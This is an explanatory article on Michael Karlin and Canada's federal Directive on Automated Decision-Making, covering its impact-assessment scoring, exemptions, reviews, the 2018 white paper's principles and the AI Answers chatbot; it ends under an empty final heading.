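# Michael Karlin and Canada's federal policy on automated decisions

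## Who is Michael Karlin, and what posts has he held?

Michael Karlin is a Canadian public servant who works on federal policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and digital services. In 2018 he was an advisor at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), the central department that supports the cabinet committee in charge of the federal government's administrative rules. TBS was then preparing the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and sets binding rules for federal systems that make or assist decisions about people. In November 2025 Karlin was acting director of policy at the Canadian Digital Service (CDS), a federal unit that builds and supports digital services for other departments, and was speaking publicly about an experimental chatbot for the government's websites.

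Karlin is mentioned mostly because of the directive. In an interview with Global Relay, Stephen Burt, the federal chief data officer, called it the first policy document on AI that the Secretariat officially put in place, and a cornerstone of the government's effort to adopt the technology while dealing with its risks. Burt said the directive predated him and he could take no credit for it. It is hard to say how much credit Karlin should get, because he was an advisor, the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, and other officials at the Secretariat were working on AI at the same time.

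### Treasury Board rules and automated decisions

The Treasury Board decides how federal departments must manage money, staff, information and technology. It leaves the drafting and much of the follow-up to the permanent officials of its Secretariat. A policy that an AI advisor there drafts can therefore bind both the department that issues visas and the one that pays out employment insurance.

Much of what the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat publishes is not binding, however. Its *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026), for example, aims to clarify "recommended functions and responsibilities" for departments that adopt AI or experiment with it, and a department can disregard this advice without breaking a rule. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, by contrast, requires the assistant deputy minister responsible for a program, or another person whom the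 department's top official names, to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the final results before an automated system goes into production. The assessment is a scored questionnaire about the system's risks, and the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes it as mandatory. If a department launches a system without the assessment, the official responsible for completing it is accountable.

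Unlike a statute, a directive is not voted on by Parliament. It imposes duties on federal officials, not on private companies or provincial governments.

The directive concerns what officials call automated decision systems, meaning technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. The rules apply to any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or "a related assessment about a client". The client is the person whose case is being decided, and an administrative decision is a ruling on that case under a federal program, such as whether a student gets a visa or a laid-off worker qualifies for benefits.

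The directive can cover a tool that uses no machine learning or doesn't make the final decision. Software that only scores files, or sorts them before an officer opens them, may still fall under the rules. Corriveau's 2018 proposal, *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, included a question about whether a system prioritises files or makes decisions end to end. Sorting can matter a good deal to the applicant, since a file that a model marks as complicated may wait longer or be read with more suspicion. Systems still in a test environment fall outside the directive.

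According to The Logic's *Bots in the bureaucracy*, the federal government experimented in 2018 with algorithms to help assess student visas, and the backlash made it rethink their role. A later immigration algorithm was the first major one to go through the formal federal assessment. Its decisions relied on personal information and had significant, lasting effects on applicants, all of which The Logic called red flags.

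A decision that nobody can explain is hard to challenge. If the government refuses an applicant's visa, Canadian administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, entitles her to a fair process, and she can ask a court to review the refusal. To have any hope of success, she has to know which facts counted against her and why. If the officer relied on a score from a model that neither of them can interpret, she cannot tell whether the model used a wrong date from her file, applied a criterion that the law does not allow, or picked up a pattern from past refusals that works against people from her country. The judge who reviews the refusal has much the same difficulty.

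GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a summary on a government wiki, states that the rules are meant to keep automated decisions compatible with transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. These issues are more urgent in decisions about benefits, because a person whose payments stop by mistake may have nothing to live on during an appeal. A fault in a model can also harm more people than an officer's misreading of a single file, because it can recur in every file that shares the same feature.

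In September 2018, while Karlin was at the Secretariat, Gill and Molnar (2018) criticised automated decision-making in Canada's immigration and refugee system. Their report, *Bots at the Gate*, was written for the Citizen Lab and the International Human Rights Program, both at the University of Toronto. They found that using tools to augment or replace human judgement in that system threatens to violate domestic and international human rights law. In their view, having an officer sign off at the end of the process did not remove the danger.

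The public was wary as well. Corriveau cited a May 2018 Ipsos poll in which 28 percent of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as who may immigrate, and 30 percent accepted algorithms that decide who gets support such as employment insurance. Polls like this measure reactions to a one-line description, and few respondents can have had a particular system in mind. But it is hard to dispute Corriveau's practical conclusion that a government service people do not trust will fail however good the technology is.

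The Secretariat, however, has made a case for automation. Human officers are slow, and two of them may read the same file differently. A biography in the speakers' list of the Canada School of Public Service's *Annual Digital Open Government Forum* (2020) describes the federal rules as a way to reduce risks and make decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. On this view, the rules exist to let departments automate, provided they do it properly.

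The dispute continues. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cited immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as examples of what happens when automated services lack human judgement. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used Canada's visa application triage system as a case study of unequal accountability between institutions and the people they deal with.

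### His posts, in order

Karlin's earliest post on record is at the Secretariat. In 2018, Policy Options, the magazine of the Institute for Research on Public Policy, published an article by him in its special feature on the ethical and social dimensions of AI. The accompanying note described him as an advisor at TBS who "specializes in public policy considerations of artificial intelligence and automation", which suggests that he worked more on policy than on engineering.

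There is no known public account of Karlin's education, his earlier jobs or how he came to work on AI, and the author's note gives no start date. In the article, which the IRPP also carries on its own site, he begins with how a federal government can stay relevant while technology and public expectations change, and only then turns to AI, as the latest in a series of digital tools. This is at most a hint that he came to AI from general work on public services, since plenty of officials with other backgrounds might write the same way.

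A 2018 work that Karlin co-wrote ties him more closely to the directive. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a scholarly paper on this kind of questionnaire, cites "Karlin and Corriveau 2018" in its discussion of Canada's version. His co-author, Noel Corriveau, was a lawyer from the federal Department of Justice on assignment at the Secretariat as a special advisor on AI. Karlin was therefore writing about the impact assessment with a colleague while it was still in development. The citation does not show who designed which parts of the assessment, or that Karlin designed it alone.

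By 2020 somebody else was leading the work. The speakers' list of the Canada School of Public Service names Benoit Deshaies, acting director of data and artificial intelligence at TBS, as the person who directed the development of both the directive and the assessment. This doesn't show that Karlin had left, but his known connection with the work dates from before the directive took effect, and crediting him with later versions would require separate evidence.

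Almost nothing is known about his career between 2018 and 2025. There is no known record of him holding a post at the Department of National Defence, or of any connection between him and the AI strategy that the department and the Canadian Armed Forces issued (DND/CAF, 2024).

In November 2025, Karlin was acting (temporary) director of policy at the Canadian Digital Service. *The feds get 4,000 website complaints a day*, an article in the Canadian technology news outlet BetaKit, gives him that title and reports on his talk at the first Ottawa Responsible AI Summit. Riehl's BetaKit newsletter, *Inside Ottawa's cautious experiment with an AI-powered digital help desk*, gives the same title in a photo caption. The talk was probably on 19 November, because the article places it on a Wednesday and Riehl wrote that the summit had happened "this week" in the newsletter, whose quiz is dated Friday,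 21 November 2025. The date he started in the post is not on record.

The unit he had joined was set up to close the gap between making policy and carrying it out. In a Harvard Kennedy School profile, Anatole Papadopoulos, who co-founded CDS in 2017 and later became its acting chief executive, said that federal officials make policy first and carry it out afterwards, when the two "should be integrated". During the pandemic, Canadians used tools from CDS and its partners to find their way through new benefit programs. Given the unit's aim, it is not odd that a director of policy would explain a prototype's design to an audience, as Karlin did in Ottawa. The job also suited his views, since he had complained in his 2018 article about the barrier between policy people and technology people.

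This work also differed from what he had done at the Secretariat, where he advised on AI policy for the whole government. At CDS his own team was building a chatbot that points people to web pages and makes no administrative decisions about them.

The Michael Karlin at CDS is very probably the former TBS advisor, but this is an inference. Other people share his name, and neither BetaKit nor Riehl mentions his time at the Secretariat. However, the name, the employer (the federal government) and the subject (the responsible use of AI in public services) all match, and few people can fit all three.

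Karlin's post since November 2025 is unknown. In September 2026 the federal government announced a new agency, Digital Transformation Canada. Kervin (2026) reported in *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof* that it will combine federal technology functions and give procurement a larger role in how the government modernises. The official plan, quoted in *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026), brings together Shared Services Canada and selected functions of three departments. Two of the three are the Treasury Board Secretariat and Employment and Social Development Canada, whose Canadian Digital Service will move to the new agency. Parts of both of Karlin's known workplaces are therefore due to join the agency, but whether he will move with them is not public.

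## How did the work at the Treasury Board Secretariat become a binding directive?

The directive goes back to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, a white paper that officials at the Secretariat started drafting in July 2017 to advise federal institutions on using AI in their own work. The April 2018 version, which the Government of Canada (2018) prepared for translation, lists the earlier drafts and the main changes. The list omits the years, but it runs from July to the following April, which puts the start in 2017.

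The drafters wrote six early versions by mid-October and released version 1.0 for open comment on 27 October. On 21 November they added sections on inclusion and cybersecurity and removed an appendix containing a risk test, noting that "it belongs more in directive format than in this white paper". They shared the text with several companies and with FNIGC, presumably the First Nations Information Governance Centre, in December, and sent it to the Privacy Commissioner in March 2018. Version 2.0, for senior management, followed in April.

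Removing the appendix from the white paper was an important decision because a directive is binding and a white paper is not. By November 2017, more than a year before the launch, at least some officials already wanted the test to be compulsory. The white paper kept the general principles, which all future Treasury Board policy on AI was meant to express.

In 2018 the Secretariat produced a first draft of the directive, which GCWiki lists among its resources. It also had an online questionnaire, an early version of which is the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*. This version has around 57 questions, and its results gave a system's impact level under what was still a "proposed" directive. The questionnaire very probably replaced the deleted risk test, since both dealt with a system's risk and the drafters had said such a test belonged in a directive. It is unclear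 how much of the original test survived.

Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board and Minister of Digital Government, launched the directive on 4 March 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's news release, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019), described the drafting process as unprecedented in its collaboration and openness. The open draft of October 2017 gives this claim some support. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and the Secretariat's 2021 edition gives 1 April 2020 as the deadline for compliance.

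### The questionnaire and its scoring problem

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) does most of the work in the directive, because its result decides which of the other rules a department has to follow. Corriveau explained the design in 2018, in a workshop proposal for NIPS, a large machine learning conference. A department would fill in an electronic survey instead of writing a long report, and the public would see the results. Each answer added or removed risk in five scoring categories:

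- the impact on individuals, businesses and communities
- the impact on government operations
- the complexity of the system
- data management
- procedural fairness

The scores produced an impact level from 1 to 4, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Corriveau singled out the question of whether a decision rests on objective criteria or leaves room for discretion, saying, "We care about this a lot".

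He called scoring the team's greatest challenge. They had built two scoring systems and thought neither was optimal, so he invited conference attendees to devise others and to run real cases through the questionnaire. Scoring is hard because someone has to decide how many points a sensitive dataset is worth relative to an irreversible decision, and the two have no common unit. If the weights are wrong, a dangerous system can end up with requirements that are too light.

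Corriveau also noted that a completed assessment is evidence of due diligence and could limit the government's liability. This gives departments a reason to complete the form, though not necessarily to do it well. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins and her co-authors described Canada's version as "checklist-style". They argued that an "impact" on a form is a stand-in for harm and can differ greatly from the harm people actually suffer.

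### From answers to duties

In the current tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. A department may take 15 percent off its raw score only if it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, or 62 points. The final score, as a percentage (presumably of the 169 points), sets the level. Up to 25 percent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

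Suppose a department builds a model that recommends whether to approve applications for a disability benefit. In this example, the figures are invented but stay within the tool's limits. The department's answers score 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 10 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 30 for the impact on people and 30 for the data. The raw score is 98 out of 169, or 58 percent. The department has 60 of 77 mitigation points, or 78 percent, which is just too low for the reduction, so the model is at Level III.

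With two more mitigation points the department would pass the threshold. Its score would fall from 98 to 83.3, or 49 percent, and the model would drop to Level II. The consequences are large, as the duties in the 2023 version of the directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat show:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system is involved | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | As Level III |
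| Explanation | Published explanation of common results | Explanation to the client with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
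| Recourse | Any options that apply | Same | Same | Same |

At Level III, the department would notify applicants for the benefit that a model was involved and publish documentation about it. An expert would review the model before launch. An official would make each final decision, and an applicant who was turned down would get an explanation and a list of ways to challenge the result. At Level II, the department could let the model refuse people by itself. Two points out of 77 would make that difference, which is hard to defend as a measure of risk. But any system with cut-offs produces cases like this, and the reduction gives departments a reason to do more mitigation.

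The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed the tool's weights over time, and the choice of technology now counts for much more. In an earlier version, the questions on the system and the algorithm together carried only 6 of a maximum 126 raw points. They now carry 32 of 169. Data and impact on people still make up well over half of the total.

The current tool has an odd rule that officials who don't know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions a lack of knowledge makes the system appear safer. The Secretariat does require a second assessment before launch, when officials should know more.

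Peer reviewers can catch errors too. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), they should first check the answers and confirm the impact level, and go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy. However, the department chooses the reviewers and may publish a summary instead of the full review. Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates its risks badly enough to rate its system Level I also avoids this check.

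Level I imposes few requirements, as a published case shows. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning system that helps manage the employment insurance workload gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low to reduce the raw score. The system was rated Level I, which requires no peer review and no notice to claimants. The rating may well be right, since a tool that helps officers organise their work is less of a threat than one that refuses claims, but claimants have to rely on the department's own assessment.

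### What the directive leaves out

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it, and so is the Invest in Canada Hub. The revenue agency's exemption is a considerable gap, since the agency deals with nearly every adult in the country. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces.

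The rules cover systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones only if the department changes them significantly. Using a system on a new group of clients counts as a significant change, but a security patch does not.

The guide also distinguishes judgement from plain arithmetic. Software that sorts applications by machine-generated criteria is covered, but not if it sorts them by age or province because a law requires it. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer is also covered, while one that directs people to government websites is not.

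National security systems are the most serious exclusion. The exemption comes from the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy that the directive supports. The Secretariat asks but does not require departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can without harming national security, and it suggests that some could still publish an AIA. Security decisions can be among the gravest that a government makes about a person, and they are the ones where the public is least likely to find out whether an algorithm was involved.

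### Reviews, compliance and amendments

The original directive called for a review every six months, which proved unworkable. The changes from the first review alone took more than 18 months to finalise. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, officials on the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, complained that their team was almost permanently in "review mode" and had less time to help departments apply the rules. They wrote the report for consultation, not as the government's official view.

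Bitar and colleagues mainly criticized the rules for being too narrow. The directive protected people outside the government but not federal employees or job applicants, although the media had reported that automated tools were shortlisting candidates for executive posts. Because the directive referred to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, some readers also concluded that tools with a smaller role were exempt, but it was meant to cover anything that could influence the outcome. Bitar and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had defined a "meaningful explanation", and that departments could keep peer reviews private and publish an AIA long after a system was running.

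The evidence on compliance was thin and not very encouraging. By the time of the review, departments had published five AIAs. Bitar and colleagues offered some reasons for the low number: the rules applied only to systems from April 2020 onward, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions might not have known about the directive. The first two are fair excuses, but the third is more troubling because the directive was binding. The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive, which could mean that there was little to punish or that nobody was checking closely. Research Money, a Canadian trade publication, also saw early signs that compliance might be a problem.

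Use of the tool has spread since then. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the federal employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that had assessed systems with it. But the last firm count of published assessments is five, and the current number is uncertain. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of compliance without a list of the systems that should have been assessed.

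The government accepted much of the criticism. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), Catherine Luelo, then the federal chief information officer, announced changes that took effect on 25 April 2023. The directive now covered internal matters such as hiring, performance management and security screening. Departments had to publish the AIA and the findings of any peer review before launch. The AIA also included new questions about the reasons for automating and the effects on people with disabilities. The amendments strengthened the rules on bias testing and explanations, and moved reviews to every two years. New systems had six months to comply, and existing ones had a year.

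The amendments did less about enforcement, and the fourth review took this up. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program approve a summary of how its system meets the rules, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. They also wanted to:

- bring in the Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, whom the 2023 text excluded
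- make departments record complaints and the cases in which staff overrule a system
- define unacceptable uses, among them some kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition

Officials also proposed loosening the rules by dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, arguing that no other federal source code had to be released. This would make the directive more consistent with other policies but remove one way for outsiders to examine a system. Some outside groups wanted much stricter rules. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada asked for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compared its proposed safeguards with those in aviation and nuclear power.

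The Secretariat planned to publish the new text in late spring 2025 and seems to have roughly kept to that schedule. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, an undated post by an advertising trade body, reported that the directive had been updated that week. Its references to a new government and the coming summer suggest June 2025. The Secretariat's current instructions for the AIA are better evidence of the update. They require departments to approve the assessment as well as review it, and they cite a reporting rule, 6.5.2, that was not in the 2023 directive and has the same number as the proposed compliance summary. At least some of the proposed changes therefore appear to have been adopted, but it is less clear what happened to the proposals on unacceptable uses and the Agents of Parliament.

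### Who did what

The white paper's title page lists no author. The 2019 news release credits the directive to open engagement with academia, industry and other governments, but does not name the officials who drafted it. Karlin was advising on AI policy at the Secretariat in 2018, so he may well have worked on both the white paper and the directive, but neither the paper nor the news release shows that he did.

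Karlin's clearest link is to the AIA. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* cites a 2018 Medium post by Karlin and Corriveau titled "The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: Take Two". "Take Two" suggests that the tool had already been revised once, which would fit with Corriveau's remark about two scoring systems.

Corriveau's own proposal records the design in more detail, and he wrote it in the first person plural, as a member of a team. Benoit Deshaies has the strongest documented claim to have led the work, but it rests on his 2020 speaker's biography. Speakers or their offices usually supply such biographies, so it is not independent evidence. His part in the third review is easier to confirm because his name is on the report. Many of the report's recommendations became the 2023 amendments.

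## What did he and the white paper argue about AI in government?

In a signed article for Policy Options in February 2018, Karlin argued that there was plenty of international debate about how AI would affect society, but much less about what it means for a government to use AI itself.

He began by saying that trust in public institutions was falling worldwide, that the Auditor General had repeatedly criticised federal services, and that the government's failed IT projects looked bad beside the private sector's advances. He thought AI might help by serving people around the clock, fitting services to their needs and taking over internal paperwork. His examples were modest. Australia and Singapore had chatbots that helped people file their taxes, and Canada was using AI to predict how infectious diseases would spread. He claimed only that such tools could help "if implemented correctly".

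The weak point in this argument is that the government must persuade people who distrust it to accept the tool that is supposed to regain their trust. In the Ipsos poll that Corriveau cited, taken three months after the article, only a minority were ready to accept it. Better service may well change minds in time, but the first applicants have to trust the system before they have seen it work.

One of Karlin's arguments was that people need "a clear path to challenging government decisions about themselves". Algorithms had already affected parole, loans and hiring, sometimes using biased data, and he doubted that a court would accept a decision nobody could interpret. He noted that the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, wanted limits on AI in critical public decisions about health, welfare or liberty, but he neither endorsed nor rejected those limits. He advised "intentional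 and careful steps", and opposed both rushing in and waiting to see how the technology developed.

Karlin saw a dilemma in how much the government should disclose about its algorithms. People need enough information to challenge a decision, but if the government discloses too much, fraudsters can manipulate the system. He gave no rule for finding the right amount.

He also argued that success would depend more on managing change than on managing projects. Public servants would have to learn to work with data, policy staff would have to work with technology staff, and departments would need more flexible ways to hire and train. The quality of an impact assessment depends on the officials who fill it in, but a department that retrained all its staff could still launch a biased model.

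The last part of the article is about democracy. Karlin asked, but did not answer, whether opposition backbenchers would have the tools to challenge a program that algorithms partly design and run, and whether courts and tribunals would be ready for cases about algorithmic bias. He also wanted systems that could serve successive governments equally well, so that new ministers would not have to wait long for officials to carry out their instructions. His account puts much of the burden on public servants, who must explain complex systems simply. Their explanations are a weak safeguard if they also run the programs they explain.

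### The white paper's seven principles

The Secretariat's officials were drafting the white paper in the same months, but it is an institutional text and its positions are not necessarily Karlin's. Still, both texts cite a 2015 Carnegie Mellon study which found that women were less likely than men to see online ads for high-paying jobs, and they describe the dilemma about disclosure in similar terms.

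A Canadian podcast, Ask AI, links Karlin to the white paper more directly. Its producers described an undated interview with him as the story of how he "started with a simple Google Doc" and took a "novel community approach" to AI policy. The April 2018 white paper is a Google Doc, and its acknowledgements describe an open process that anyone could join, so Karlin very probably started it. But the producers' description is promotional, and the paper had so many contributors that no particular sentence can be attributed to him.

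The Government of Canada white paper sets out seven principles, which in shortened form are:

1. People should always be governed by people, and should perceive that they are.
2. AI systems should reflect public service values and human rights obligations.
3. Organisations are accountable for what their AI systems do, and should build systems that others can audit.
4. Systems should be as transparent as privacy and national security allow.
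5. Organisations need a reliable backup for when a system fails, and for people who cannot use it.
6. Development teams should be diverse and include people who can judge the ethical and social effects.
7. Organisations should limit the harm to employees and, where feasible, build the systems with them.

Few people would object to any of these, so the worked examples are more informative. In one, a department trains an algorithm on past business grants and finds that businesses owned by women who have changed their names are at high risk of failing. The white paper argued that deriving this information was not necessarily unethical and that what mattered was how the department used it. It said the department should compensate so that these women had an equal chance of a grant. It also warned that removing a sensitive variable may not help, since a system can infer ethnicity from a name. It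 did not say how large the compensation should be or who should set it, and people would be more likely to disagree about those questions.

### Responsibility and human review

The drafters based their view of responsibility on the claim that AI is software and "does not have agency". They admitted to describing AI in human terms for convenience, but warned that treating a system as responsible for its actions would let the organisation behind it escape accountability. Ministers answer for their departments, and this accountability passes down to deputy heads and other officials, whether or not a department uses AI.

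Officials are harder to hold to account when they can't explain what a model did. A neural network reaches a result through a very large number of small calculations, many of them learned from data, so an auditor may be unable to reconstruct why it refused a particular claim. The white paper therefore called for departments to concentrate on the quality of training data and on repeated testing and audits. It suggested that departments might have to build or commission their own algorithms, keep ownership of the algorithms and input data, and retain the training data for as long as a system is in use. Otherwise a private supplier would hold some of the government's power to decide.

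They expected courts to decide how much explanation is enough, and to demand more explanation from a machine than from a human case manager. They recognised that human explanations are also flawed, because officials forget things and take incomplete notes.

The drafters also did not assume that a human reviewer would catch the machine's mistakes. An officer must be willing to question a recommendation that looks authoritative, and must see both the original application and the reasons for the machine's result. The drafters wanted officers to record why they departed from a recommendation, and wanted someone to monitor these cases for mismanagement or collusion.

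The record-keeping could backfire if officers have to justify disagreeing with the machine but not agreeing with it, because a busy officer would then have a reason to agree. That could weaken the directive's main protection at Levels III and IV, which is that a person makes the final decision. A department could avoid this by asking for reasons in a sample of both agreements and disagreements.

### Notice, opting out and risk

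The white paper proposed that departments tell people, before they apply, that an algorithm will process their application. Departments would also link to a plain description of how the decision is made, including the data sources and recent audits. Anyone who received a negative decision could have an informed human assessor review the application.

The drafters were less sure about letting people opt out in advance. Opting out would give applicants more control over their personal information, but running a second process might be impractical and expensive, so they called for more research. The right to a human review after a refusal is a reasonable compromise, although it does little for someone who needs the money before the review is finished.

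The binding rules are weaker on both points. The 2023 directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires no notice at Level I and does not guarantee that a person will reconsider a refused client's case.

This difference follows partly from another idea in the white paper, that rules should be proportionate to risk. The drafters asked whether all federal programs needed equally strict governance, since only some are critical to people's well-being. They planned a tool to assess how much automation suited a program, with guidance tied to the risk score. The AIA later put this idea into practice.

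Given the technology of the time, they wanted to prohibit AI from making unsupervised decisions about staff, regardless of score. Software that measures productivity needs a constant supply of data about each employee, which they compared to ongoing surveillance, and it may misjudge people who work effectively but at different hours or in different ways. Despite these concerns, the directive did not protect federal employees until 2023.

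### How much should an applicant know?

Suppose a department uses a model to decide claims for a sickness benefit, and a claimant who was refused asks what information the model used. Disclosing this might help her correct a mistake, but it might also help a fraudster cheat.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, offer a way to tell. Algorithms rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for whatever the decision-maker really wants to know. Disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if a proxy is loosely tied to the thing it stands for, people can change it easily, and the change leads to a wrong decision. Applied to four invented inputs, the test gives quite different results:

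| Input to the model | Tie to entitlement | Can the claimant change it? | Likely effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, from employers' records | Close | Only by working more | She can correct a wrong record |
| Whether the file has a medical certificate | Close | Yes, by getting one | Eligible people complete their files |
| Wording of her written statement | Loose | Very easily | Fraudsters copy wording that succeeds |
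| Postal code | Loose | Only by moving, or lying about her address | She can question whether the model is fair |

Only the third input gives the department a strong reason for secrecy. Even then, it could stop using the wording or give it less weight, since decision-makers can often choose algorithms that are harder to game. Karlin described the dilemma as one of releasing too much or too little information, but here it matters more which information the department releases. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket warnings about gaming are exaggerated, and that institutions can usually disclose a good deal without causing it.

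A more serious objection is that the department has its own reasons for secrecy. In a follow-up article, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers are imperfect agents of the public and can use warnings about gaming to hide bias, inefficiency or neglect. They want the pattern of a system's errors to help decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the sickness benefit model wrongly refuses 90 of every 1,000 eligible claimants but wrongly approves only 5 of every 1,000 ineligible ones. This imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the department would have to rebut. Much higher error rates for one social group would create the same presumption.

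Karlin's worry is still reasonable, because fraud against benefit programs is a real danger, and an organised group that files hundreds of claims can test and exploit a weakness that no single claimant would find. Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure sometimes has real drawbacks. Their proposal is also difficult to apply in practice, because somebody has to see the error data before any presumption can apply, and the department usually holds that data.

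The white paper noted that no organisation had a clear mandate to handle complaints about biased data or the design of algorithms. It suggested an oversight body that could examine algorithms the government kept from the public. This could be anything from an ad hoc advisory board to a permanent office with staff. Cofone and Strandburg likewise recommend giving different audiences different amounts of information. For the sickness benefit, the department could tell every claimant which facts counted against them, publish its error rates, and show the full model only to the oversight body. That would meet most of Karlin's concern about fraud while letting the oversight body judge whether the secrecy was justified.

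Van den Boom takes a more radical view in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that in areas such as welfare and health, gaming a system can be a legitimate way to resist and contest it. The proposal is deliberately speculative. It is persuasive when a claimant learns to word a truthful application so that a crude model does not reject it, but much less so when someone invents an illness.

### General intelligence and wider risks

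Both texts are about the government's own use of AI. The white paper expressly leaves out automation in the private sector and its effects on society. It also covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one task. It gives the example of a system trained to identify high-risk travellers, which cannot simply choose to learn translation. The paper says general intelligence would have significant policy implications, but sets it aside as "highly theoretical".

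That judgement is out of date by late 2026. A single general-purpose model can now translate a letter, write software and summarise a case file, and AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision. People still disagree about what counts as general intelligence, but the leading systems are no longer limited to one task. The federal government has had to adapt, and its *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* web page now lists guidance on working with AI agents.

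The white paper's argument about accountability holds up better than its description of the technology. The claim that software merely follows instructions is harder to defend when an agent picks steps that no official specified. But the white paper held the department responsible because the department chose to use the system and could otherwise blame the machine, and that reason grows stronger as systems do more by themselves.

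Karlin has no known public position on the larger dangers that some researchers associate with advanced AI, such as human extinction or systems that escape human control. When he wrote in 2018 that there was "a lot at stake", he was discussing public services and democratic institutions.

Little else he has written is on record. He and Corriveau wrote a 2018 Medium post about the AIA, which *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* cites under the account name "supergovernance". No signed article by him is known from later years. His next documented public remarks are from the November 2025 talk on the chatbot, which Riehl attended.

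## What has he said about the government's AI chatbot?

At the Ottawa Responsible AI Summit in November 2025, Karlin spoke about AI Answers, an experimental chatbot that answers questions using the federal government's web pages. He said the government receives up to 4,000 complaints a day about its website, which has about 10 million pages. People who can't find what they need often phone a call centre or visit an office, which he said can be less accessible for those with "complex needs". The Canada.ca Experience Office, which runs the chatbot's trials, counts over 3,000 daily responses to its feedback tool, so 4,000 is probably the total for a busy day.

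Karlin said the chatbot began as a proof of concept that one person made on a Friday afternoon, and he did not claim to have built it. According to the Canada.ca Experience Office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026), the office built the product with Karlin's unit, CDS, and with content teams across government. BetaKit called the builders "Karlin's team", but his documented role is explaining and defending the design in public.

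### How AI Answers finds an answer

A user types a question in ordinary words. The software checks it for personal details, turns it into a short search query, searches government websites and downloads the pages it needs. A language model, which in the trials was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then uses those pages to write an answer of about four sentences and links to one page where the user can check it. Users can ask only three questions per conversation, because the office found that in longer conversations the model relied more on its training data and less on government pages.

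Riehl asked Karlin why the government was using an American model when it had an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. He replied that Cohere's approach, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), was "really difficult" on a site so large and changeable. A RAG system looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model along with the question, so that the model doesn't have to rely only on its training. Many of these systems search copies of documents indexed in advance, and when a web page changes, its copy stays out of date until somebody updates it. If only 1 percent of 10 million pages changed in a month, 100,000 copies would need updating.

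Karlin said this would take a number of people "to constantly curate the data". His team had instead built agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to "sniff out new websites, or updates to websites". The office's description is slightly different. It says the system searches for and downloads pages when a question comes in. This is still RAG in the broad sense, since the model answers from text the system has just retrieved, but it differs in when the system fetches that text.

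His argument is therefore one against using a store prepared in advance, but a weak one against using Cohere, whose models could presumably answer from freshly downloaded pages too. The office calls its design "model-independent", and Karlin said that Cohere might still fit somewhere in the system.

The federal budget of 4 November 2025 was a good test of live search. The team added special instructions for budget questions within an hour of the announcement, and the office reports that every question about it got a clear, accurate answer. Staff still had to test questions and correct web addresses by hand that day. Live search also repeats any mistakes in the pages it uses. During the third trial, the employment department discovered that its site had outdated instructions for submitting forms. With a curated store, somebody might have caught this before the model used the page.

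### Collecting as little as possible

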